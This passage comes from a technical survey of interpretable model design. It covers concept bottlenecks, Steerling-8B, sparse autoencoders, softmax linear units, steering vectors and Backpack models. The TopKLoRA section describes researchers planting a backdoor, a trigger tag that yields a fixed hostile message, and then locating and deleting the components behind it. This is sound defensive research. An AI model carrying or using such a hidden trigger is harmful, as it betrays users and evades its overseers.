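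Some of Koh and colleagues' results look like leakage, although they do not use the word. They trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, then replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. The error rose slightly, so the decoder must have depended on something in the scores other than the true values. Their joint bird model, also trained with λ at 0.01, got 3.1% of attributes wrong, close to the sequential model's 3.4%, but its species error was 4.4 points lower. Corrections helped it less than they helped the independent model. Koh and colleagues say this was partly due to the makeshift values they had to insert, so this comparison at most suggests leakage.

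More direct evidence comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in which Guide Labs trained two language models with about 1.5 billion parameters each and a layer of named concepts. At the start, both models' output layers received the true concept labels in place of the predicted scores. In one model, the share of true labels fell to a half and stayed there. In the other it fell to zero, so the loss for predicting words could reshape the scores freely. A judge then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words that each concept promoted matched its name. The first model reached about 3.7, and the second stalled near 2.6. Both predicted text equally well, which shows that concepts can drift from their names without any effect on performance that would reveal the drift. The experiment measures how far the concepts drifted but does not identify the extra information they carried.

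The surest remedy is to stop the decoder from learning to use the extra information. Independent training does this by giving the decoder only true labels, but its error on birds was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Koh and colleagues also tried a milder change, giving the joint model's decoder probabilities instead of unbounded scores. This made corrections work better but raised the error to 22.4%.

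### Concept embedding models

The loss of accuracy is worst when the list is incomplete. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a task in which photographs of faces belong to 256 classes but have labels for only six yes-or-no concepts. Six yes-or-no values have 64 combinations, so a decoder that receives nothing else can predict at most 64 of the 256 classes.

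Their solution is to represent each concept by a vector, which has room for more than one number does. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. It also computes the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The decoder receives these vectors for all the concepts, joined end to end. If p is 0.1 for a concept that an expert knows is present, the expert sets p to 1, and the decoder receives c⁺ instead of 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻. Training includes such corrections at random so that the decoder learns to respond to them.

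Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that these models match or beat ordinary networks in accuracy and improve more from corrections than earlier concept bottlenecks do. Adding unlabelled units beside the named scores is a simpler way to recover accuracy, but they found that it makes corrections much less effective, because the decoder can use the unlabelled units instead.

The formula has the form of a mixture bottleneck with two components, since p and 1 − p are non-negative and sum to one, but the network computes both vectors afresh for every input, so there is no fixed vector to inspect. If we set the same concept to "present" for two photographs, the decoder receives two different vectors, and the difference between them can encode any information about the photographs that helps with the task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conjecture that accuracy recovers because the vectors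 keep more information about the input. They consider it a strength that the vectors carry meaning beyond the labels, but a reader who wants the name to describe the component fully would see this as leakage built into the design.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Guide Labs has taken the approach furthest with Steerling-8B, a language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) by filling in masked ones. The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final layer, which scores each possible token.

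At each position the transformer produces a vector h. One small network scores 33,732 named concepts and another scores 101,196 unnamed ones, each independently between 0 and 1. Every concept has a fixed, learned vector. The layer multiplies these vectors by their scores and adds them up, so that

h = k + u + ε

where k is the sum over named concepts, u is the sum over unnamed concepts, and ε is the residual, meaning whatever the two sums miss. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at a time. The final layer is linear, so the score of each possible token is exactly the total of what the concepts and the residual contribute to it.

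The residual makes this a much weaker constraint than a true bottleneck. Since the residual ε is h minus the other two parts, the three always add up to h and the layer loses no information. Whatever the other two parts miss passes through the residual. Training discourages the model from relying on the residual by randomly deleting parts of it, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

Nobody had concept labels for a trillion tokens, so Guide Labs made them with other models. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, which gave 14 million distinct tags, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs had a language model score the groups for coherence, dropped about 17,000, and had the model name the rest. It then merged near-duplicates and added about a hundred labels for things like tone to produce the final list. A smaller model learned to apply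 the list and labelled 11 billion passages. Guide Labs fixed the names before training Steerling, but most of the list came from clustering rather than from anyone deciding what the model should represent.

To check whether the names make sense to people, Guide Labs took 100 concepts and showed nine annotators the words that were unusually common in each concept's passages. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and no coherent one in 17%. In a blind test on 34 concepts, raters scored on a five-point scale how well different names fitted the same words. The list's own names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of neighbouring concepts 2.72 or less. These results support the names as descriptions of the passages, but neither study tested the vectors that Steerling learned for the concepts.

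The labels also leave open where in a passage a concept occurs. Training combines the concept's scores k₁ to k_n at the masked tokens into the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_n)

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 combine to give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One high score is enough to match the label, even if it falls on the wrong word.

### How much of Steerling's output the names explain

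Guide Labs measures the share of each prediction that passes through concepts by taking the absolute contributions of k (named concepts), u (unnamed concepts) and ε (the residual) to a token's score, then dividing the sum of the first two by the total. The share averaged 0.876 before instruction tuning (further training on questions and answers) and 0.893 after it, leaving 11 to 12% for the residual. This is only an upper limit on the share that passes through named concepts, because it includes the unnamed ones, which make up three quarters of all concepts. Ignoring the signs can also overstate the role of concepts. If the named concepts contribute +3, the unnamed ones −3 and the residual +2, the measure attributes 75% to concepts, although their contributions cancel out and the residual accounts for the whole score.

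Removing the residual would make the share 100% by definition. Guide Labs tried this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but kept the residual after the model became clearly worse at predicting text. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

The complete layer, bypass included, appears to reduce performance only slightly. Guide Labs trained networks with and without it on the same data, at sizes up to a few billion parameters. For conventional models that predict the next token, the fitted curves imply that ten times more computation cuts the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For models that fill in masked tokens, as Steerling does, it cuts the loss by about 11% and 15%. So the penalty did not grow with scale. The faster improvement doesn't show that concepts help, because the small concept models start with a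 handicap that fades as they grow. The list of concepts stays the same length at every size, so the layer's share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest model to about 4% in Steerling. The largest runs also used far less computation than Steerling, about 1/250 as much with the layer and 1/760 without it.

At full size, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size from other developers scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling is a usable language model, but this comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer affects its scores, because the other models had different training data and 2 to 16 times more training computation.

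Guide Labs reports an error of 0.002 for detecting named concepts in new text, but this is weak evidence of how well Steerling recognises concepts. The error is an average over 33,732 concepts, and the labelling model assigned only about eight of them to each held-out passage. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, would score about 0.0023.

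The check on meaning is more informative. Because the final layer is linear, applying it to a concept's vector gives the tokens the concept promotes on its own, much as a single-component test would. A language model rated how well these tokens matched the concept's name, averaging 3.77 out of 5. A 4 means the tokens mostly fit, with minor noise, and a 3 means a significant number are off-topic.

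To test control, Guide Labs took 72 random concepts and added each one's vector to the transformer's internal vectors while the model wrote 128 tokens. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The two ratings are combined using their harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
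|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Adding the vector, before further training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Adding the vector, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before the further training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. The further training included short phases that trained the model to raise a concept's score and produce its characteristic words when that concept's vector was added. So a named vector did not give reliable control by itself, and part of the final result comes from training the model directly for that control. Even after this training, the combined score was no better than the earlier model had achieved with a description in the prompt. The method also changes the transformer's earlier layers, so it does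 not test what happens when a person edits one score in the concept layer.

### When the needed concept is missing

If the severity of a knee's arthritis depends on a feature outside the ten concepts, correcting those ten cannot supply the missing information. A strict bottleneck either loses that information or encodes it under another concept's name. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) say that strict concept bottlenecks often reduce accuracy because they lose information in this way.

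The usual answer is a bypass, but Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the bypass may also carry information about the named concepts. If it does, a radiologist can set the bone-spur score to zero and the decoder will still receive evidence of the spur through the bypass. Gao and colleagues describe a language model that uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the bypass. Steerling's training penalises correlation between the named and unnamed sums, but that correlation still rose during instruction tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86 on Guide Labs' measure.

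Someone also has to inspect the unnamed concepts after training, which is the work that naming was supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues' speech model separated background noise that no label had marked, and a list made to describe speaking style would probably have left it out. Even Guide Labs' list of 33,732 concepts, 38% of which are scientific, reflects the text it came from. The labelling process cannot recover a concept that the first round of tags missed, so anyone looking for one in Steerling would have to search the 101,196 unnamed concepts and the residual.

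## The case for training freely and extracting components afterwards

Learning components from a task and naming them in advance both require someone to choose the number of components before anyone knows how many the network needs. The alternative is to train the network without a bottleneck and look for its components afterwards. Supporters of this approach argue that a few dozen components could not hold all the features of a capable network, which represents far more features than it has coordinates. A feature here is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as text being in Korean. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies are unlikely to pay millions of dollars more in training costs to get the same performance from a more readable design. On this view, researchers should extract components from the models that developers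 actually build.

### How more features than dimensions can fit

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. The smallest example has two features, with strengths x₁ and x₂, stored in a single number h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads them back as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is present, at 0.5, the readings are 0 and 0.5. Both pairs are correct. If both features are present at those strengths, h = 0.3, so the readings are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. But if each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 400, so the network can represent the extra feature with only rare errors.

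Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether small networks learn such schemes. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then reconstructs the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when features were usually present. When they were usually absent, it represented more than two, at other angles. A version without the ReLU never represented more than two.

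Five directions can be spread evenly around a plane, like lines from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. If each has length one, its dot product is 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Fully activating one feature therefore produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour, which a negative offset and the ReLU can remove.

If real networks represent more features than they have dimensions, no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. Mixture bottlenecks could have the same problem. Their K weights can vary in K − 1 dimensions, and a nonlinear decoder could use combinations of weights to represent more than K features.

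### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and only a few are present in any input, it may be possible to recover them from the network's activity. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

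They recorded the neurons' values at 8 billion points and trained a sparse autoencoder on the recordings. For each recorded vector x, the autoencoder computes an activation f_i for every direction d_i in its dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those directions:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + … + f_Md_M

Here M is the size of the dictionary, W_e is a learned matrix, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. Every direction has length one. Training minimises

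‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_M)

where the first part is the squared reconstruction error and the second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the activations. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the offset b_d is zero, and the recorded vector is (1.2, 1.6). Activations of (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both reproduce it exactly. The first set adds up to 2.8 and the second to 2, so the second, which uses only one direction, has the lower penalty. The penalty also introduces a small error, because with λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest when the third activation is 1.95 rather than 2.

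As in a mixture bottleneck, the autoencoder's output combines fixed vectors with non-negative weights, but the weights need not sum to one, and the dictionary can be much larger than the layer. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 directions and focused on one with 4,096. They argue that the typical direction in it is interpretable and that together the directions explain a substantial part of what the layer does. Since the autoencoder learns only to reproduce the recorded activations, a direction's effect on the model's predictions gives a separate check on its interpretation. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether the model is really made of these features or they are just a convenient description.

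### Why one neuron at a time is not enough

Before turning to sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition. They even let only one neuron be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain why with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network can predict the next token with certainty when A occurs but must split its prediction among three tokens otherwise. The cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, is then (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the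 loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features.

The same reasoning applies to a mixture bottleneck with a temperature so low that it uses one component at a time. With 100 such features and ten components, nine features could each have their own component while the other 91 share the tenth, for a loss of 0.91 × ln 91, about 4.10. Putting ten features on every component lowers the loss to ln 10, about 2.30. Minimizing this kind of loss can produce ten components with mixed meanings even though nine clean ones were possible.

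The example assumes that all features are equally different from one another. If two features predict similar tokens, combining them harms prediction less than combining unrelated ones, so the groups may still make sense to a person. Bricken and colleagues also note that squared error, which their autoencoder uses, does not necessarily favour mixed meanings. Their objection is therefore strongest against constraints built into language models, which learn by predicting tokens.

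### The softmax linear units experiment

The classic warning about building in readability comes from an earlier experiment at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function in a language model's neuron layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where each neuron's value is multiplied by its own softmax weight. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, but one spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. The idea was that this would encourage training to give features their own neurons.

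Models with the new function alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then followed the function with layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard average and spread. This removed almost all of the performance loss. At every size up to about 50 billion parameters, the modified model performed like an ordinary one between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large.

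To measure readability, the researchers compared 60 neurons from the modified model with 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes. Some of them rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the raters typically saw 20 passages on which it was strongly active, and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the modified models' neurons passed, against about 35% of the ordinary models'. At 64 layers the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of only about five neurons out of 60. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but the old activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary and modified models.

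The normalization also let features avoid the pressure. The new function turns the vectors (4, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the second looks like weak activity. Normalization then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so the next layer receives the same input in both cases. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look weak where people inspect it and still have its full effect on later layers.

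Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples from before and after normalization and found that, among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common afterwards. The sorting was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron. In a note added later, they say they have become more pessimistic about the ratings, because the strongest examples do not show what a neuron does when weakly active. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that neurons looked clearer at their strongest activations, but poor evidence that each had only one meaning.

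They still thought the change worthwhile because it let them understand many neurons in the first layer, where they had made very little progress before. But the result shows that a model can regain its performance by using a channel that is barely visible in the inspected numbers. The decoder after a mixture bottleneck could do something similar by amplifying small differences between the mixture weights.

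### Testing extracted vectors one at a time

Researchers can also test components one at a time in a model without a bottleneck. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) does this with two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Researchers usually make one by taking the average activity on texts with some property and subtracting the average on texts without it. The result often combines several concepts, which Hiramatsu and colleagues try to separate.

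In one test, the texts with the property were medical questions and answers, and those without it were general instructions and responses. In another, the two groups were unsafe and safe responses. Hiramatsu and colleagues matched each internal vector from the first group with the most similar one from the second and subtracted the two. They trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 directions on these differences, with four directions active on average. They then added each direction alone to the model's activity while it answered ten general instructions. A language model judge compared these answers with the model's normal ones and described the changes.

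In the medical data from Qwen, this gave separate directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and clinical disease. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept a direction if its description was relevant to the data, matched the direction's effect on 128 further instructions, and did not duplicate another. They kept 36 of 128 directions across two datasets, two models and two depths.

They tested how consistent the effects were by steering the model on another 128 instructions and having a judge name the main concept that appeared each time. The table gives the average similarity of those names, with 1 meaning identical. It includes a version that uses singular value decomposition (SVD) instead of the autoencoder. SVD is a standard method for finding a few perpendicular directions that account for as much of the data as possible. Brackets show the number of directions kept.

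| Data | Model and depth | Ordinary steering vector | Sparse autoencoder | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen, half | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) |
| Medical | Qwen, three quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) |
| Medical | Llama, half | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) |
| Medical | Llama, three quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) |
| Unsafe | Qwen, half | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.384 (7) |
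| Unsafe | Qwen, three quarters | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.446 (4) |
| Unsafe | Llama, half | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe | Llama, three quarters | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | 0.385 (1) |

The autoencoder's directions were more consistent than the ordinary vector in seven of the eight settings. In the exception, the ordinary vector happened to represent one narrow topic, cyberattacks. SVD scored higher than the autoencoder in five settings, so consistency does not require an autoencoder. But the two methods found different concepts, and some of SVD's had little to do with the data, such as a direction for climate change from the medical texts.

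Hiramatsu and colleagues passed randomly chosen difference vectors through the filter and found that it accounts for part of the autoencoder's advantage. Language models wrote and scored the descriptions and named the concepts, with no human labels to check them against. The results show that some extracted vectors have a recognisable effect on their own, but they do not give a complete list of what the model represents, or even of the medical concepts in the data.

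Adding a vector also differs from the single-component test in a bottleneck, where putting all the weight on one component replaces everything that reaches the decoder. An added vector leaves the model's existing activity in place, so the outcome also depends on the instruction and on how strongly the experimenter adds the vector.

### Sparse components in an adapter

TopKLoRA is a middle course that leaves the original model unchanged and builds sparse components only into what fine-tuning adds. It modifies LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. For an input x, an ordinary adapter adds BAx times a constant, where A reduces x to r numbers and B turns them back into a full-sized vector. Those r numbers are as arbitrary as the coordinates of an ordinary layer, because B can undo any rotation of them. In *Interpretable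 Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) instead add

(α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

where TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and α is a constant. Each of the r components now has a row of A that decides when it is active and a column of B that it adds to the model. This removes the freedom to rotate the components, leaving only their order and scale arbitrary. The adapter trains on the task alone, with no reconstruction to perform.

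Masiak and colleagues tested it on models with a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, which the models learned to answer with a fixed hostile message. They then ranked the adapter's components by how much each contributed to the difference between triggered and normal behaviour. Going down the ranking, they looked for the smallest set that stopped the backdoor completely when deleted and preserved it when kept alone. The table shows median results for Gemma, a 26-layer model. Its last two columns give the share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that survived the deletion.

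| Layers with an adapter | Size of set, ordinary LoRA | Size of set, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, ordinary LoRA | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

With nine layers, deleting selected TopKLoRA components removed the backdoor and kept nearly everything else. Deleting random sets of the same size from those nine layers left the backdoor intact, so the choice of components mattered. With a single layer, deleting the selected components also destroyed most of the useful training.

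This is a strong result for locating a behaviour, but a weaker one for understanding how it works. The set in the nine-layer model contains about 300 components, which Masiak and colleagues do not interpret individually. Their search also requires knowing the trigger, which someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know. And the adapter covers only what fine-tuning added, while the original model, which still does most of the computation, has no such restriction.

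### What extraction leaves out

Advocates of building interpretability in during training reply that an extracted dictionary never reproduces the model's activity exactly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimates that replacing the real activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ usually made a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers could make this worse. The estimate is two years old and depends on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that the right curve is hard to find. But it shows why a large amount of computation can be missing even when the loss rises only slightly. A strict bottleneck leaves no activity outside the dictionary, though designs with a bypass do.

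Even an accurate reconstruction may divide the activity in ways the model does not use. Masiak and colleagues object that autoencoders learn to reproduce activity rather than to find what causes behaviour. Suppose a layer produces (10, 0.1) and the sign of the second number determines the answer. Leaving that number out adds only 0.01 to the squared error but removes the information needed for the answer. Separate training runs can also give different dictionaries. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained parameters. A readable dictionary is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the features in it.

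Others doubt that extraction is needed as often as its supporters assume. The evidence on neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* supports this doubt, as does a result from the company Goodfire described in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. This shows that most activations matter little at any moment, though a neuron that is rarely active can still have several meanings.

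Anthropic's interpretability team, which published both the softmax linear units and the sparse autoencoder work, has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey reports more progress in translating internal activity into text, although those tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team also changed its priorities because it wants to investigate misbehaviour in current models and monitor reasoning that the models do not write down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

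These decisions give us less reason to expect that extraction will soon yield a full list of a large model's parts. They are not evidence that built-in components would do better at that scale. Even Steerling, a fairly small model with built-in components, keeps a residual.

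## Whether a component tested alone shows what it does in a mixture

The single-component test shows what the decoder does with b_k alone, but a working network rarely, if ever, gives the decoder only one component. Whether the test also shows what b_k contributes to a mixture depends on the decoder's form and the mixtures it was trained on.

### When the decoder is linear

Suppose the decoder multiplies its input by a matrix M and adds a fixed vector c, so that D(z) = Mz + c. This is called an affine function, or a linear one if c is zero. For any weights that sum to one,

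D(w₁b₁ + … + w_Kb_K) = w₁Mb₁ + … + w_KMb_K + c

= w₁D(b₁) + … + w_KD(b_K)

The second line holds because the weighted copies of c add up to c. So the K single-component outputs determine the output for every mixture. If the weights don't sum to one, as in some of the designs below, c has to be counted separately.

Language models add one more step, in which a softmax turns the decoder's scores into probabilities. A mixture's scores are exactly the weighted average of its components' scores, but this isn't true of its probabilities. Suppose one component alone gives three words the probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. Averaging the scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities, each raised to the power of its component's weight, and rescaling the results to sum to one. An equal mixture therefore gives 0.14, 0.72 and 0.14, so the middle word is the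 most likely even though neither component ranks it first. A reader can work this out from each component's full set of probabilities, but not from a list of each component's top word.

### Effects that appear only in mixtures

With a nonlinear decoder the test can miss a component's whole function. Take the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the decoder

y = 4z₁z₂

Suppose a network computes 4z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the weights of two components and sum to 1. Each component alone gives 0, so testing them separately suggests that neither has any effect. An equal mixture gives 1, the largest value any mixture of the two can reach. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 still give 0.36, so a mixture can be mostly one component and behave quite differently from it. A network can produce this effect without multiplying the weights. The function 1 − |z₁ − z₂|, which takes only two ReLU units, also gives 0 for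 each component alone and 1 for the equal mixture.

For a smooth decoder with one output there is a limit on how wrong the test can be. If L is the most that the decoder's slope can change per unit of distance, the output for a mixture z differs from the weighted average of the single-component outputs by at most

(L/2) (w₁‖b₁ − z‖² + … + w_K‖b_K − z‖²)

This follows from approximating the decoder by a straight line around z. The weighted average of the components is z itself, so the straight-line parts cancel in the average and only the curvature is left. In the product example, L is 4 and each component lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the equal mixture, so the limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the error. The test is therefore safe if the decoder is nearly linear over the region of the mixtures, or if nearly all the weight usually falls on one component.

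### Corners the decoder has never met

Now suppose the weight on b₁ never rose above 0.7 in training. The decoders y = z₁ and y = z₁ + 5 max(0, z₁ − 0.8) give identical outputs on all the training data, so their training loss is the same. At the corner, where z₁ = 1, the first gives 1 and the second gives 2, so the training loss does not determine the result of the single-component test.

The same problem affects most experiments that alter a network's internal activity. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural internal vectors fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a vector r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common methods on real models, including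 replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and all three produced vectors that diverged from the natural ones.

Moving a network into a state that real inputs don't produce is harmless if the next layer's matrix maps the change to zero, because the rest of the network then computes what it would have anyway. It is harmful if the change activates a pathway the network never uses on real inputs. Grant and colleagues show with constructed examples that such a pathway can produce exactly the output the experimenter hoped for, so a sensible-looking result doesn't guarantee that the component works the same way in real mixtures. They add that the harm depends on the claim. Someone who only wants a calmer voice can use a component that produces one on its own, whatever the mechanism, but someone who claims that the component makes real sentences calm needs more evidence. The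 same concern applies to the style tokens, which Wang and colleagues multiplied by 0.3 before testing.

Training can make the test inputs less unusual for the model. Grant and colleagues added a loss that keeps altered vectors close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, it reduced the divergence between the two without lowering the accuracy of their method. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* relies on a related idea for input words. Steerling learned by filling in masked tokens, so masking a word to measure its effect produces the kind of input it was trained on. A designer could do something similar for components by replacing the weights with the nearest one-hot vector in a small share of training steps.

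### Checks on a finished model

The easiest check is to record the weights on a large sample of real inputs. If the largest weight is usually above 0.9, a one-hot vector is close to what the decoder normally receives. The spread of the weights can be measured as 1 divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 1 for a one-hot vector and K for equal weights on K components. For the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 it is 1.96, so the mixture is about as spread out as an equal mixture of two components. The figures should be kept separately for each component, since an average can hide a component that never gets more than a third of the weight.

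The inputs that put the most weight on the component are a second source of evidence. If a style token sounds breathless when tested alone, the recordings that use it most should sound breathless too. A mismatch suggests either that putting all the weight on one component gives the decoder an input unlike those it was trained on, or that the component has a different effect when mixed with others. A match supports the result of the test, but the evidence is only correlational because those inputs also put weight on other components.

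To test whether two components interact, one can give each half the weight and compare the output with the average of their single-component outputs. In the product example, the difference is 1. Ten components have 45 pairs and 64 have 2,016, which a computer can still compare but a listener can't. Testing pairs can miss effects that need three components. The decoder y = 27z₁z₂z₃, with one component along each axis, gives 0 for every single component and every pair, and 1 for an equal mixture of all three.

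It also helps to remove a component from real mixtures, by setting w_k to zero and dividing the other weights by 1 − w_k so that they again sum to one. The change in the output shows what the component was doing alongside the others on that input. In the equal mixture of the product example, removing either component takes the output from 1 to 0, an effect that the single-component test missed. The two effects add up to 2, though the output was only 1, so removal effects can't be read as shares of the output. Removal can also hide a component's role if another component does the same thing.

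Finally, one can move from a real mixture towards the corner in small steps, using the weights (1 − t)w + t·(one-hot vector) as t goes from 0 to 1. For the product decoder, starting at the equal mixture, the output falls as 1 − t². For the decoder with the extra term, the output rises steadily until z₁ reaches 0.8 and then climbs six times as fast. If real inputs never go beyond 0.7, the steep part gives no information about the component's normal role. This check takes little more work than the original test, and it shows how much of the result comes from weights within the range of real inputs.

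### Backpack models

Some designs make these checks less necessary by keeping everything after the mixture linear. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave each of the 50,257 words and word pieces in a vocabulary 16 learned vectors, called sense vectors. To predict the next word, a transformer reads the text so far and computes a non-negative weight for each sense vector of each word in it. The model adds up the weighted vectors, and a linear output layer turns the sum into a score for every word in the vocabulary, so the transformer affects the prediction only through the weights.

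For each of the 16 senses, the weights over the words in the text sum to one, so the model in effect forms 16 mixtures and adds them. The available components change with the text, because a word's senses can contribute only if the word is there, but each sense vector is the same in every text. Applying the output layer to a sense vector shows exactly what it adds to each word's score, apart from the weight it is multiplied by.

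This required a larger model. The table compares the largest Backpack with a standalone transformer the same size as the one inside it. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Measure | Backpack, 170 million parameters | Transformer, 124 million |
|---|---|---|
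| Perplexity on web text like the training data | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Accuracy in predicting words that depend on distant context | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| Accuracy on a test of English grammar | 76.3% | 81.9% |

The Backpack also took longer to train, and Hewitt and colleagues did not compare it with a transformer of 170 million parameters or train larger versions.

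The sense vectors have fairly consistent roles. For the word "science", one sense raises the scores of "fiction" and "denial", and another raises the scores of "replication" and "citation". Sense 12 captures general relatedness for almost all words. The similarity between two words' sense 12 vectors had a correlation of 0.52 with human similarity ratings on a standard list of word pairs, compared with 0.49 for the word vectors of a transformer with six billion parameters.

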